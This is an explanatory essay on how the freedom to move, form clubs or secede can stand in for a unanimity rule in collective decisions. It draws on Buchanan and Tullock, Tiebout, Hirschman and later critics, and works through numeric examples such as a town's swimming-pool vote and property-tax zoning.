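# Exit, secession and competitive federalism as substitutes for unanimous consent

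## What problem is the freedom to leave meant to solve?

Groups that share a government, a building or a budget must make some decisions that bind every member. A unanimity rule, under which a decision passes only if every member consents, gives each member a veto over decisions that would harm them. But among more than a few people, unanimous agreement takes a lot of time and effort and is often impossible. Since the 1950s, several economists, including Charles Tiebout and James Buchanan, have argued that the freedom to leave can give people much of the same protection without requiring everyone to agree. A dissatisfied resident might move to another town or join a private club, and a dissatisfied region might secede, or withdraw to form its own political unit. Under competitive federalism, a system in which governments inside one open economy compete for residents and capital, even the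 possibility of departures should restrain each government.

Suppose a town of 900 households votes on a $1.8 million swimming pool, to be funded by an equal tax of $2,000 per household. The pool is worth $3,500 each to 600 of the households and $500 each to the other 300, who would hardly use it. Under majority rule the pool passes, and each of the 300 ends up $1,500 worse off, with no way to stop the project and no claim to compensation.

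### The veto and its price

Buchanan and his fellow economist Gordon Tullock built a theory of constitutions on losses of this kind. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) divides the costs that arise from living with other people's choices into two parts. External cost is the loss a person expects from collective decisions taken against their interest, such as the $1,500. Decision cost is the time, effort and bargaining needed to reach a collective decision. Buchanan and Tullock also count private harms, such as factory smoke, as external costs, but they complained that economists had written at length about these harms and hardly at all about the losses from collective decisions.

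*The Rule of Unanimity* argues that a rational person would always want a veto if decision costs were negligible. An outsider has no agreed way to weigh one household's pleasure in swimming against another's dislike of the tax that pays for it. Consent makes the comparison unnecessary, because a household that is free to refuse but still agrees must expect to be no worse off. A town can still take on projects that some people dislike under this rule, since the people who gain can pay the people who would otherwise lose.

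In the pool example, suppose the town charges the 300 reluctant households $500 each and the 600 keen ones $2,750 each. That raises the full $1.8 million, the reluctant households lose nothing, and the keen ones are still $750 ahead, so every household can accept it. Now suppose the pool were worth only $2,200 to each of the 600. A majority would still approve it at an equal tax of $2,000, but it would fail under the unanimity rule, because its total worth to the town would be $1.47 million, less than it costs, and no division of the bill could win every vote.

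Economists sometimes use a weaker test, which counts a project as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* notes that this is little comfort to losers unless they are actually paid. Under a unanimity rule they must be, because they can otherwise veto the project. But consent is evidence only of what people expect, and a badly informed household can agree to a mistake. "No worse off" also means no worse off than before the vote, so a veto protects the existing arrangement, whether or not it is fair.

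Buchanan and Tullock nevertheless expect sensible people to accept weaker rules for most purposes. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* gives the reasoning as a sum of two costs. Let N be the number of members and k the number who must agree before the group can act. Each person has an expected external cost C(k) and an expected decision cost D(k), and prefers the rule that makes

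C(k) + D(k)

as small as possible.

At k = 1, any single member can commit the whole group. If anyone in a town could order repairs to their own street and property taxes rose to cover the bill, each resident would get most of the benefit of their repairs but pay only a small share of the bill, so the town would spend far too much on roads. As k rises, fewer decisions go against any given person, and C(k) falls until it reaches zero at k = N. D(k) rises with k, steeply near N.

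Hold-outs cause the steepness. The original pool is worth $2.25 million to the town and costs $1.8 million, leaving a gain of $450,000 to share. If all 900 households must consent, any of them can refuse until it gets a large share of that gain, and all of them can try this at once. Buchanan and Tullock suggest that in large groups bargaining costs might approach infinity once one counts the bargains that never happen. A slightly weaker rule makes holding out much riskier. In *The Costs of Decision-Making* they cite towns where a fifth of the nearby owners must object to block an exception to the zoning plan. An owner there who demands too much risks getting nothing, because the developer can settle with the neighbours instead. With an 80 per cent rule for the pool, the 600 supporters need only 120 of the 300 opponents, and can turn down any who ask too much.

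The best k depends on what the group is deciding. People will want something near a veto over decisions that could take their property, but will accept much less control over traffic lights. Buchanan and Tullock find that a bare majority of 51 per cent has no obvious advantage over 49 per cent as a general rule for groups.

Buchanan and Tullock also argue that everyone might agree to a voting rule that does not require unanimity, because a person choosing a rule for many years ahead does not know which votes they will lose. A household that loses the vote on the pool may win the one on the library. They concede that this reasoning has little relevance to a society split into classes or ethnic or religious groups that form predictable coalitions, when one of those coalitions starts with a clear advantage. If the same 300 households lose every vote, their losses never even out, so they have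 the greatest need for some other protection.

### Why people hide what they would pay

A town could avoid much of this trouble by selling each service separately to whoever wanted it, but some services cannot be sold this way. The encyclopedia's standard example is a street light. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from seeing by it, and her use leaves no less light for him. Economists call such a thing a public good. Street lighting is more exactly a local public good, because everyone in an area shares it and it is of little use elsewhere. A swimming pool has a gate, so it is closer to a club good, which members share and non-members can be kept from using.

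In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a local radio station that costs 150 and that anyone can pick up. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money, and the same holds for Sally, so if both are self-interested they end up with no station although both wanted one. This free-rider problem gets worse as groups get larger. David Hume observed in 1739, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia's *The Free Rider Problem*, that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the rest.

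Taxation deals with refusal to pay, but the government still has to guess how much lighting people want. If the town based each household's tax on how much the household said it valued the lights, households would have a reason to understate that value. Economists have designed schemes of side payments that make it in people's interest to answer honestly, but the payments are large. Tiebout argued in 1956 that people reveal what they really want through their choice of town.

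People hide their preferences less than the simple theory predicts. In a typical experiment, ten people receive €10 each and decide in secret how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone gives everything, each goes home with €20; a lone free rider would take €28. If people were purely self-interested, they would put in nothing. Real groups usually put in between 40 and 60 per cent of what would be best for them all. They give more when they can talk face to face and less as the game goes on, though contributions never fall to nothing. The economist Leif Johansen also found little sign that voters systematically misstate their preferences in elections. However, an ordinary vote gives them little reason to do so, because a voter's own tax does not depend on the answer. Under a unanimity rule with compensation it does, so a household can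 hope to pay less by pretending to dislike swimming.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman named the alternatives exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving a group, place or supplier instead of trying to change it. Voice means trying to change it from within, by voting, arguing or protesting. One of Hirschman's cases was the Nigerian railway, whose dissatisfied customers switched to trucks and buses. Gofen (2012) observes in *Entrepreneurial Exit Response to Dissatisfaction with Public Services* that exit in this sense requires an available alternative, and that most writing on the subject describes a choice among alternatives that already exist. Residents who have the right to leave a town cannot use it if there is nowhere else to live.

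The exit cost is everything a person gives up or pays to leave. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalls having treated exit as generally costless, except where loyalty held people back, and voice as costly, since complaining takes time and sometimes money. That is roughly true of switching brands of soap, but not of leaving a town, which may mean a new job and a new school. Hirschman came to think that voice had been underrated, partly because its cost can turn into a benefit. Buchanan and Tullock had similarly allowed that people who enjoy political argument will mind decision costs less and can accept rules closer to unanimity.

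In *Federalism and Individual Sovereignty*, Buchanan (1996) writes that a customer who gets a bad product in a market can go elsewhere, whereas a political decision applies to every member of a unit. Members have no comparable way out, he argues, unless the constitution deliberately creates one by dividing power among several governments. Buchanan thought voice still mattered even where people could leave. One vote is more likely to decide the outcome among 100 voters than among a million, so small units help even the people who will never move.

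If the household that objects to the pool can veto it, the town doesn't build it, and the household keeps its home and its $1,500. If the household leaves instead, the town builds the pool anyway, and the household escapes the tax by giving up its home. But being able to leave also limits the household's losses. As Buchanan and Tullock noticed, a person who can move never has to lose more from bad collective decisions than the cost of moving.

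### Four ways of leaving

The simplest form of exit is to move to another town. A household can do this without asking its neighbours, provided that it can afford the move and the other town will accept it. But it has to give up everything the old town provides, including the good services as well as the unwanted pool.

People can also move one activity from the town to a separate club. The 600 keen households could found a swimming club, pay $3,000 each and still come out $500 ahead, and the other 300 would owe nothing. If the pool were worth only $2,200 to each of the 600, they would not found the club, so in this example the outcome for both pools is the same as under the veto. One person can choose whether to join a club, but founding one takes enough people to cover the cost. A Liberty Matters essay, *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015), explains why this counts as a kind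 of consent. Unanimity can mean that any number of people who agree may go ahead, or that the whole political body must authorise the action. *The Calculus of Consent* starts from the second meaning, while a club needs only its own members' agreement. Joining a club does not release anyone from the town's taxes. Parents who pay for a private school, for example, usually still pay for the public one.

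Internal exit fills that gap by letting people withdraw from a government's taxes and services without moving house, as when a town lets a household give up the public pool and stop paying for it. A single household could use it, but only with the government's permission and only for services the town can withhold, which excludes street lighting. Buchanan and Roger Faith used the same term in 1987 for what is really a theory of secession, as a later note, *The Theory of 'Internal Exit', a comment on Buchanan and Faith (1987)*, makes clear.

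In secession, a group withdraws from a political unit and takes its territory with it to form a new one. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* discusses a contrast that the philosopher Allen Buchanan (not the economist James Buchanan) draws with emigration. Emigrants leave without affecting the state's authority over everyone else, whereas secessionists stay where they are and end its authority there. Philosophers therefore ask when a group has a moral right to secede, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on secession frames the issue this way. If the 300 opponents of the pool all lived on one side of the river, they might try to form their own town, but they could not do so if they were scattered across the existing one. Few national constitutions explicitly provide for secession; *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* lists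 only those of Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Secession can reduce private incomes as well as public services, because political separation affects markets, according to the note on Buchanan and Faith.

So leaving is easier for some of the 300 households that lost the vote than for others. A tenant who works from home might be gone within a month, while a widow who has lived on the same street for fifty years may find every way of leaving worse than a $1,500 loss. A veto would have protected both equally without requiring either to move, if 900 households could ever have agreed. How much of that protection can the freedom to leave provide, for whom, and what must they give up to get it?

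## How far can the option to leave do the work of a veto?

For most of their chapter on decision costs, Buchanan and Tullock assume that nobody can leave the group. Its members are then like two isolated traders who know that no other buyer or seller exists. Both would gain from a trade, but each has reason to haggle because the other has nowhere else to go. In a competitive market, a buyer gains nothing by haggling over the going price, because the seller can find another buyer.

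Near the end of the chapter they drop the assumption and let people choose among several governments that provide the same services. They argue that because anyone can move to a more agreeable government, the cost of migration limits both what people can lose and what they will spend on bargaining. External costs and decision costs both fall, which is one of their reasons for preferring small governments wherever a decision has little effect on outsiders.

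### The most a resident can lose

Suppose that life in the present town is worth V(home) to a resident, life in the best alternative is worth V(elsewhere), and the move itself costs m. If the town's decisions impose a loss L, the resident stays as long as

V(home) − L ≥ V(elsewhere) − m.

So the largest loss the town can impose without driving the resident out is

V(home) − V(elsewhere) + m.

Suppose a household values living in its current town at $100,000 and living in the best alternative at $95,000, and moving would cost $8,000. The town can impose a loss of up to $13,000 before the household would be better off leaving. Of this, $8,000 is the cost of moving and $5,000 is the current town's advantage over the alternative, which economists call a locational rent. The "cost of migration" therefore has to include both amounts. Under a veto, the limit would be zero. For someone who already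 lives in the town that suits them best, exit protects as well as a veto only if moving is free and another town is just as good.

The option to leave limits only the losses that a household can avoid by leaving. A household will not give up $13,000 to avoid a $1,500 loss on the swimming pool, and once it has paid, moving will not recover the money. Ten votes that each imposed a loss of this size over ten years would cost it $15,000, which is more than its exit cost, but it would never have a reason to leave unless it foresaw the later votes.

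Leaving protects homeowners less than tenants. If a town permanently raises its taxes, buyers will pay less for its houses, so an owner who sells still bears part of the loss, while a tenant who moves does not. If leaving saves the owner only half of every dollar lost, the limit doubles from 13 to 26. Buchanan and Tullock expected free movement to spare people "unduly large and continuing capital losses", but an owner cannot escape a fall in the price of a house by selling it.

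The limit at home also depends on what other towns do. If the best alternative town imposes a loss of 10 on households like this one, V(elsewhere) falls to 85 and the limit at home rises to 23. If every town imposes the same loss, the household cannot escape it by moving. This matters for minorities, because a group that is outvoted in one town may be outvoted on the same issues in the next.

The option to leave similarly limits how much the household will spend on bargaining. Suppose a planned road would cost it 20. If it could not leave, it might sensibly spend almost 20 on lawyers and lobbying if that were sure to stop the road. If it can leave at a cost of 13, it will spend no more than 13.

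Both limits bear on the choice of voting rule. Under any rule, the external cost a person expects cannot exceed their exit cost, provided that they can foresee the losses and escape them by leaving. If leaving were free and other towns were just as good, external cost would be zero under every rule, and the best rule would be the one with the lowest decision cost, which Buchanan and Tullock point out is dictatorship. Hotel guests accept a similar arrangement, with no vote on the breakfast but the option to stay elsewhere the next day. In his later essay on federalism, Buchanan expected exit to restrain state and provincial governments "quite independently" of how they made their decisions.

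Easy exit would be most valuable in deeply divided communities. Buchanan and Tullock think such communities cannot manage the bargaining that near-unanimous rules require, yet their members are too afraid for their lives and property to accept a weaker rule. They themselves recommend leaving more activities in private hands. Even with the option to leave, the voting rule still matters a great deal when leaving costs 13, because a majority can impose any smaller loss without anyone leaving.

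### Can a few movers protect everyone else?

Many people would never move, but Buchanan argued that the freedom to leave protects them too, because a government that exploits its residents will lose the few who are sensitive to how it treats them. He thought only a "relatively small share" of people need to be ready to leave.

In a simple example, a town has 1,000 residents and a government that wants as much revenue as it can get. The government must charge everyone the same amount on top of what their services cost. Some residents will leave if the charge goes above 3, and the rest only if it goes above 13. At 3, everyone stays and the government collects 3,000. At 13, the first group leaves and the government collects 13 from each resident who stays. If 230 stay, that comes to 2,990, so the government does better to keep the charge at 3. If 231 stay, it comes to 3,003, so the government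 raises the charge to 13. A few residents who are ready to move are therefore not enough to protect the rest, since it takes 770 of them to protect 230.

The result depends on the ratio between the two limits. The charge stays low only if the stuck residents make up no more than 3/13 of the town (about 23 per cent). If they would leave once the charge exceeded 4, rather than 13, just over 250 movers could protect everyone else. A small number of movers can therefore protect people slightly less mobile than themselves, but not people who are far less mobile.

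In a real town, exit costs vary gradually from one resident to the next. If the most that residents would pay before leaving ranged evenly from 0 to 13, the government would collect the most revenue by charging 6.5 and letting half of them go. Some of those who stayed would have paid nearly 13. Other residents' readiness to leave would give them real protection, though much less than a veto would.

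Buchanan's claim is stronger when the movers have most of the money, because the protection they give others depends on how much revenue would leave rather than how many people. He was thinking of people who shift investment and trade across borders as well as those who migrate. Suppose the town taxes income at a single rate, and residents earn $100 million between them. A hundred high earners, who earn $80 million of this, would leave if the rate went above 3 per cent. The other 900 residents would stay until it passed 13 per cent. A 3 per cent tax on everyone raises $3 million, while a 13 per cent tax on those who stay raises only $2.6 million, so a town that wants the most revenue would keep the rate at 3 per cent, and the 100 would protect the 900. But if the movers were 800 young tenants who earned $30 million, a 13 per cent tax on the remaining 200 residents would raise $9.1 million,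 and the 800 would protect nobody.

This assumes that everyone pays the same charge or rate. If the government can tell the two groups apart, it can charge the movers 3 and the rest 13. With 900 movers and 100 stuck residents, it would collect 4,000 instead of 3,000 and lose no one. It could do this less openly by giving newcomers a discount, or by letting the bus service decline while it looks after whatever the movers care about. People who cannot leave would then need a rule requiring equal treatment, and the movers have no particular reason to fight for one.

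To protect the other residents, the movers must also want roughly what those residents want. Everyone in the example dislikes the charge, so a threat to leave over it helps them all. But Buchanan and Tullock's external costs often come from decisions that other residents like. If the 600 households that want the swimming pool are also the ones most willing to move, the town has even more reason to build it, and the 300 opponents are worse off for having mobile neighbours. Movers can protect others against waste and overcharging, but they help much less when residents disagree about what the town should provide.

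Buchanan suggested another way people might benefit from other governments without moving, which he called "virtual exit". Residents can see that a neighbouring government does things differently and demand the same at home. He thought that what people in Central and Eastern Europe saw of Western economies, culture and politics was critical to the revolutions of 1989–91, and asked how those revolutions would have fared without television. Such comparisons work through voice, so they may help residents persuade their government, but they don't limit what residents lose if persuasion fails.

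### How much do movers need to know?

People can respond to a bad deal only if they notice it, and most know little about what their local government does. When pollsters in the late 2000s asked Americans to guess how much their local public schools spent per pupil, the average guess was $4,231 and the median was $2,000. Education Next's *Educating the Public* puts the true average for these respondents' districts at more than $10,000.

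Ignorance on this scale seems hard to reconcile with studies that find public services to be more efficient in regions with many local governments than in those with a single large one. To explain this, Teske, Schneider and colleagues (1993) argued in *Establishing The Micro Foundations of a Macro Theory* that a minority of informed residents who shop around could put pressure on local governments, which would benefit everyone. Similarly, few shoppers compare the price of every item, but a shop that wants to keep those who do must keep its prices down for everyone. They used a survey of more than 500 households to study these informed residents separately from the average resident. They also added the cost of gathering information and the strategic interests of local governments to Tiebout's model.

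This weakens the objection from ignorance, because it shows that the average resident's knowledge is the wrong thing to measure, but it gives weaker support to the claim that everyone benefits. A survey of households can identify who is well informed, but it cannot by itself show that a town keeps its taxes down because of them. An earlier version, *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* (1992), concludes only that a class of informed residents "may satisfy" the most important assumptions of Tiebout's model. As in the previous example, everyone benefits only if the informed movers account for enough of the town's revenue and the town cannot offer them a separate deal.

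The people most likely to be informed are those who are moving anyway. In *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, Fischel (2006) answers sceptics who doubt that anyone would move house over a crumbling pavement by pointing out that asking about local services takes almost no effort once a family has decided to move for some other reason. The family will also pay for the move whichever town it picks, so m drops out of the comparison. With the earlier values of 100 and 95, a town could impose a loss of only 5 on such a newcomer before the other town became the better choice, compared with 13 for a settled resident. But Fischel notes that American households move less than they used to, so they have fewer occasions to compare towns.

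*Residential Mobility in London* (1995) reports a postal survey which found that taxes and services were important factors in households' decisions to move in four London boroughs. The survey covered the few years when local government relied on the poll tax, a flat charge on each adult. People who moved to boroughs with low taxes and good services were more likely to give those as reasons than people who moved the other way.

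Yet the charges in Lambeth and neighbouring Wandsworth stayed far apart. In 1990/91 Lambeth charged £497 and Wandsworth £149. Two years later Lambeth charged £425 and Wandsworth nothing, so the gap had grown from £348 to £425. Three years is a short trial, but if informed movers were protecting the people who stayed in Lambeth, they did not prevent a very large gap.

### Stopping a decision and escaping it

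Suppose each of the 300 households that oppose the pool could leave town at a cost of $1,000. At an equal tax of $2,000 they would lose $1,500 each, so they would leave, and the 600 supporters would have to pay for the pool alone. The supporters would do better to cut the opponents' tax to $1,500. Each opponent would then be $1,000 worse off and just willing to stay. Under a unanimity rule the town would have to cut their tax to $500, so by threatening to leave, opponents get a third of the compensation they would get with a veto.

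The threat to leave can stop a bad project. If the pool were worth only $2,200 to each supporter and opponents were taxed $1,500, each supporter would owe $2,250, so they would drop the idea. But if leaving cost more than $1,500, no opponent would go. The majority could then build the pool at an equal tax, even though it would cost the town $330,000 more than it was worth. Exit prevents a decision only when the departures would make it cost its supporters more than it is worth to them, whereas a household with a veto can stop the pool however much its supporters stand to gain.

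A veto and the option to leave differ most when a decision destroys something that money cannot replace. If a town wants to build a pool on a meadow where a family has walked for thirty years, the family can save the meadow with a veto. If it leaves instead, it loses both the meadow and its house.

On the other hand, a veto can only block proposals. If a town refuses to build a pool, a household that wants one cannot get it with a veto, but it could move to a town that already has one instead of having to persuade all 899 neighbours.

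Buchanan defined coercion as having to do or submit to things that one would not voluntarily agree to, and he wanted political institutions that minimize it. A household that accepts a loss of 12 because leaving would mean losing 13 has still been coerced in this sense, unless its decision to stay counts as agreement.

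## Does moving reveal what people want from local government?

In the 1950s the economists Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave argued that no market could determine how much to spend on public goods. Musgrave concluded that only politics could settle the amount, because people have a reason to hide what they would pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, accepted this for national spending but argued that it need not hold for local services such as schools, police and parks. This was a large exception, since in fiscal 1954 American local governments spent about $17 billion on goods and services, compared with about $15 billion by the federal government outside defence.

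Fischel traces the idea to a graduate seminar that Musgrave taught in 1951 or 1952, where Tiebout presented it so jokingly that Musgrave could not tell whether he was serious. A few years later, a colleague complained to Tiebout about the cost of local services in Evanston, Illinois, and Tiebout asked why he didn't just move.

A national government has to find out what a given population wants, whereas a town's taxes and services are already more or less set. A family leaving the city can therefore compare suburbs much as a shopper compares priced goods. One family looks for good schools and another for a municipal golf course. Neither can avoid paying for the services by pretending not to want them, because living in the town means paying its taxes. By moving or staying put, each family shows which package of taxes and services it prefers.

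### Seven assumptions and a beach

Tiebout built his model on seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely, and they go to the community that best suits their fixed preferences.
2. They know what each community taxes and provides, and they respond to the differences.
3. They have a large number of communities to choose from.
4. Jobs do not tie them to a place. Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
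5. One community's services neither help nor harm people in another.
6. Each package of services has a best community size, at which the cost per resident is lowest.
7. Communities below their best size try to attract residents, those above it try to lose some, and those at it try to stay there.

A community has a best size only if something in it cannot grow, and Tiebout's example is a beach. Suppose the best size is 13,000 residents, who together want 500 yards of beach. If the beach is 600 yards long, the community cannot double in size, because 26,000 residents would want 1,000 yards. Anyone else who wants to live there must look elsewhere. They lose nothing if they find an identical town, but otherwise they must settle for their next best choice.

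People in this model therefore get only roughly what they want. To find out what an exact match would require, Tiebout built a more extreme version. He kept the first five assumptions, assumed that the services needed double when the population doubles, and allowed an infinite number of communities, each with a different package. Everyone then finds exactly what they want, because a community can have a single resident. Such a community is unanimous only because it has no collective decisions to make. Tiebout admitted that this model might reduce the answer to "the trite one of making each person his own municipal government", and he called it "not even a first approximation of reality".

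### Three towns with nothing to vote on

Tiebout's main idea also works with much larger towns. Suppose 300 households form three groups of 100, which want their local government to spend 2, 5 and 11 per household. Each household loses the difference between what it wants and what it gets. If all 300 share one government and vote by majority, the government spends 5, the level the middle group wants. The households that want 2 lose 3 each, those that want 11 lose 6 each, and the total loss is 900.

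No bargain within the single government can reduce the total loss of 900. Raising spending from 5 to 6 would help 100 households by 1 each and hurt 200 by the same amount, and cutting it to 4 would also help 100 and hurt 200. Households with a veto could insist on compensation, but the payments would only move the loss from some households to others.

Separate towns can reduce the total loss. If the households that want 2 and 5 share one town and those that want 11 have another, the loss falls to 300. How the groups divide matters as much as the number of towns, because putting the households that want 2 and 11 together and leaving those that want 5 on their own brings the loss back to 900. With three towns, one for each group, nobody loses anything.

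The residents of each of the three towns then agree on its spending, without anyone having had to persuade anyone else. Majority rule, a unanimity rule and a dictator picked at random from the residents would all produce the same budget. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, external cost and decision cost have both fallen to zero.

*The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout* (Stiglitz 1982) showed that residents can agree even when they are not alike. Suppose a town needs both doctors and builders, who want different things from it. If there are very many towns and very many people in each occupation, a town that leaves builders worse off than other towns do will lose all its builders. The doctors therefore want whatever arrangement is best for them while leaving the builders as well off as they would be elsewhere. The builders reason the same way about the doctors, and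 both groups end up wanting the same taxes and services. But such a town cannot redistribute income, because any group that paid for another's benefit would leave.

A household's choice of town still reveals less than a purchase at a market price. If the towns spend 2, 5 and 11, a household that picks the one spending 5 shows only that its ideal spending lies between 3.5 and 8. If moving costs 1, a household already living there will stay if its ideal is anywhere from 3 to 8.5. More towns would narrow the range, and higher exit costs would widen it. The household also chooses a whole package, so its move does not show whether it came for the schools or the beach.

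Tiebout recognised that the cost of moving can keep people in towns whose services they don't want. If lifeguards across the country win higher wages, taxes will rise in every beach town, and residents who don't much care for the beach must decide whether the tax saving is worth a move. If moving is too expensive, they stay, and the towns keep paying for lifeguards these residents would rather do without. Tiebout replied that private markets have the same problem, since shoppers also pay to travel to the shops. The comparison is partly fair, but changing towns costs a household far more than changing shops.

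### What movers leave out of account

*The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs' and Tiebout's* argues that Buchanan thought Tiebout was wrong, though economists often treat the two as allies. It introduces an unpublished comment by Buchanan on Tiebout's 1956 paper. Buchanan saw mobility as a cause of inefficiency, not as a force that brings similar people together.

Buchanan and Goetz (1972) objected in *Efficiency limits of fiscal mobility* that people who move consider their own tax bill but ignore how their move changes everyone else's. Suppose two towns have identical libraries, each costing $12,000 a year however many people use it. One town has 100 households, which pay $120 each, and the other has 200, which pay $60 each. A household in the small town would save about $60 by moving. If it values living in the small town at $40 more than living in the large one,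 it will still move and come out about $20 ahead. But its 99 former neighbours must together pay another $120, while its 200 new neighbours together save only about $60. The libraries still cost $24,000 in total, so the tax changes cancel out, leaving a net loss of the $40 by which the household preferred the small town.

Tiebout's towns avoid this problem at their best size, where the cost per resident is lowest. One more resident then adds about as much to the town's costs as they pay in tax, so nobody else's bill changes. The objection applies to towns that are too small or too large, and it undermines Tiebout's assumption that such towns will correct their size themselves. It also depends on people having some reason besides taxes and services to prefer one place to another, such as a job, which Tiebout ruled out by assuming that everyone lives on dividends.

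Foldvary's *The Tiebout Model* quotes Buchanan and Goetz's conclusion that each household's tax would have to depend on its locational rent, so that households that gained most from living in a particular place would pay the most. In the library example, the small town could keep the household by cutting the household's tax to just under $100 and charging more to neighbours who were more attached to the town. But the town would have to know how attached each household was, and every household would have a reason to understate its attachment. Moving was supposed to solve this problem, which is the one Samuelson and Musgrave started with.

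Migration can also be excessive when a place has wealth to share. Stiglitz points out that if the Canadian province of Alberta spends its oil revenue on public services, people may move there for a share of the oil. Alberta could prevent this by giving its current inhabitants ownership claims, so that newcomers gained nothing from the oil. Stiglitz also shows that a payment from a well-endowed place to a poorer one can leave everyone better off, because it reduces crowding in the richer place. But when there are many rich places, each has little reason to pay, because it has little effect on migration by itself. Buchanan and Wagner (1970), in *An Efficiency Basis for Federal Fiscal Equalization*, had already argued on efficiency grounds for federal payments that even out differences between governments.

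### Arrangements that nobody can leave

Economists call an arrangement of people among towns an equilibrium if no household can gain by moving, and efficient if no change could make someone better off without making anyone worse off. In an inefficient equilibrium, people could therefore unanimously agree to a change even though none of them has a reason to move.

Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, gave a rigorous version of Tiebout's theory in which an equilibrium exists and is efficient, but it needed very special assumptions that make local public goods "essentially private". Tiebout's extreme model has the same weakness. If twice as many residents need twice as much of everything, people save nothing by sharing, and the problem that makes public goods interesting disappears. Bewley then relaxed the assumptions in a series of examples and found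 that an equilibrium might be inefficient or not exist.

The 300 households can get stuck in this way. Suppose they live in two towns, each with 50 households from each group. Both towns spend 5, so no household can gain by moving, even if it knows everything and can move at no cost, and the total loss stays at 900. Tiebout assumed that people already had many communities to choose from, and he did not explain where the variety would come from.

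Stiglitz describes two islands, one with a long beach and the other with a fine ski slope. If the skiers happen to settle on the beach island and the swimmers on the ski island, the skiers may build an artificial hill and the swimmers may build a poor beach. Nobody has built a road to the good beach or developed the good slope, so no single skier or swimmer wants to switch islands. A capital city can stay crowded for the same reason. Its residents might all be better off if half of them moved to a provincial town, but the first to move would find very few services there.

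A developer could in principle organise the move and keep some of the gain. But Stiglitz doubts that the developer would always be paid enough, because people who hear the plan might carry it out themselves and keep the whole gain.

### Following the rich

Tiebout's argument is simplest if everyone in a town pays the same tax, but American towns rely heavily on property tax, which rises with the value of the house. Suppose a town has 100 houses worth $400,000 each and spends $6,000 per household on services. A tax of 1.5 per cent covers the cost. A family that builds a $100,000 house there will pay about $1,500 for the same services, and its neighbours will have to cover the other $4,500. If enough families do this, the owners of the larger houses will want to start again in another town, and the newcomers will have a reason to follow them. Nechyba (2007), in *The Efficiency and Equity of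 Tiebout in the United States*, calls this the musical chairs problem, and it may leave no equilibrium.

Hamilton (1975), in *Zoning and Property Taxation in a System of Local Governments*, proposed using zoning, the local rules on what people may build, to solve the problem. Coate (2011), in *Property Taxation, Zoning, and Efficiency*, explains the reasoning. If the town requires every house to be worth at least $400,000, nobody can live in a less valuable house there and pay less than their services cost. Nobody will build a more expensive house there either, because the owner of an $800,000 house would pay $12,000 in property tax for $6,000 of services and would do better in a town with an $800,000 minimum. Each town ends up with houses of equal value, and each household pays exactly what its services cost. The property tax then works like a price, and people can sort themselves as Tiebout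 described.

With this repair, Tiebout's model needs even more communities for people to choose from. If households want three different levels of spending and four sizes of house, they need twelve towns instead of three. The zoning rules also keep out people who cannot afford the minimum house, and those people have no vote in the town that excludes them.

Fischel (2000), in *Municipal Corporations, Homeowners, and the Benefit View of the Property Tax*, defends Hamilton's conclusion. He compares homeowners to a company's shareholders, who want it run well because its decisions affect the value of what they own. Local government decisions affect the value of homeowners' houses in the same way. Stiglitz finds that tenants may have the opposite incentive. A tenant who minds rubbish in the streets less than most people do may vote against collecting it, because cleaner streets would attract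 newcomers and raise the rent by more than the tenant thinks they are worth. So even where people choose their town freely, their votes inside it may not show what they want.

Other economists dispute that the property tax works like a price. *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (Zodrow and Mieszkowski, 1986) treats it as a tax on capital that can move elsewhere, and finds that governments relying on it provide fewer services to residents.

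Coate objects that existing residents write the zoning rules, which bind only new houses, so people may not face the full range of towns that Hamilton assumed. If residents of the town with the cheapest houses raise the minimum size for new houses, their own small houses become scarcer and rise in price, while any new, larger houses contribute more in tax. These residents gain in the short run, so they have a reason to close the town to the poorer households that need it. Barseghyan and Coate (2016), in *Property Taxation, Zoning, and Efficiency in a Dynamic Tiebout Model*, found that when governments choose their own zoning, no equilibrium is both efficient and stable against small disturbances. In one equilibrium, governments zone too strictly and households buy more housing than they want. Coate's examples preserve part of Hamilton's result, since each town still has similar houses and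 an efficient level of services. But some households have to buy a larger house than they want, and people can be worse off overall than they would be without zoning.

### When does sorting settle down?

Poorer households' chase after richer ones can also end without zoning. Coate describes a 1993 model by Dennis Epple and two colleagues in which people have the same tastes but different incomes. Poorer households stay out of the rich town because it spends more in total than they want to pay for, even though each unit of service would cost them less there. In Nechyba's earlier work, where the stock of houses is fixed, house prices stop the chase. A small house among large ones has a tax advantage, but the buyer pays for it through a higher purchase price. This is an example of what economists call capitalisation, in which good services raise local property prices and high taxes lower them.

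Savvateev, Sorokin and Weber (2018), in *Multidimensional free-mobility equilibrium*, proved that stable sorting exists under much more general conditions. They assume that the population is very large, that towns become extremely expensive per head when they are very small, and that hardly anyone is exactly indifferent between two towns. The last assumption can fail when people differ in only one respect, because a whole block of them may be indifferent at once, and a tiny change in taxes can then send them all to the other town. When people differ in two or more respects, those who are indifferent normally form only a thin line between the groups, so a small change moves only a few of them.

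This largely answers Bewley's worry that an equilibrium may not exist, but not the worry about efficiency. Savvateev and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for any number of towns, but even when it is efficient for that number, everyone might be better off with fewer towns. They conclude that whether free movement makes people better off depends on the setting, and that only empirical research can settle it.

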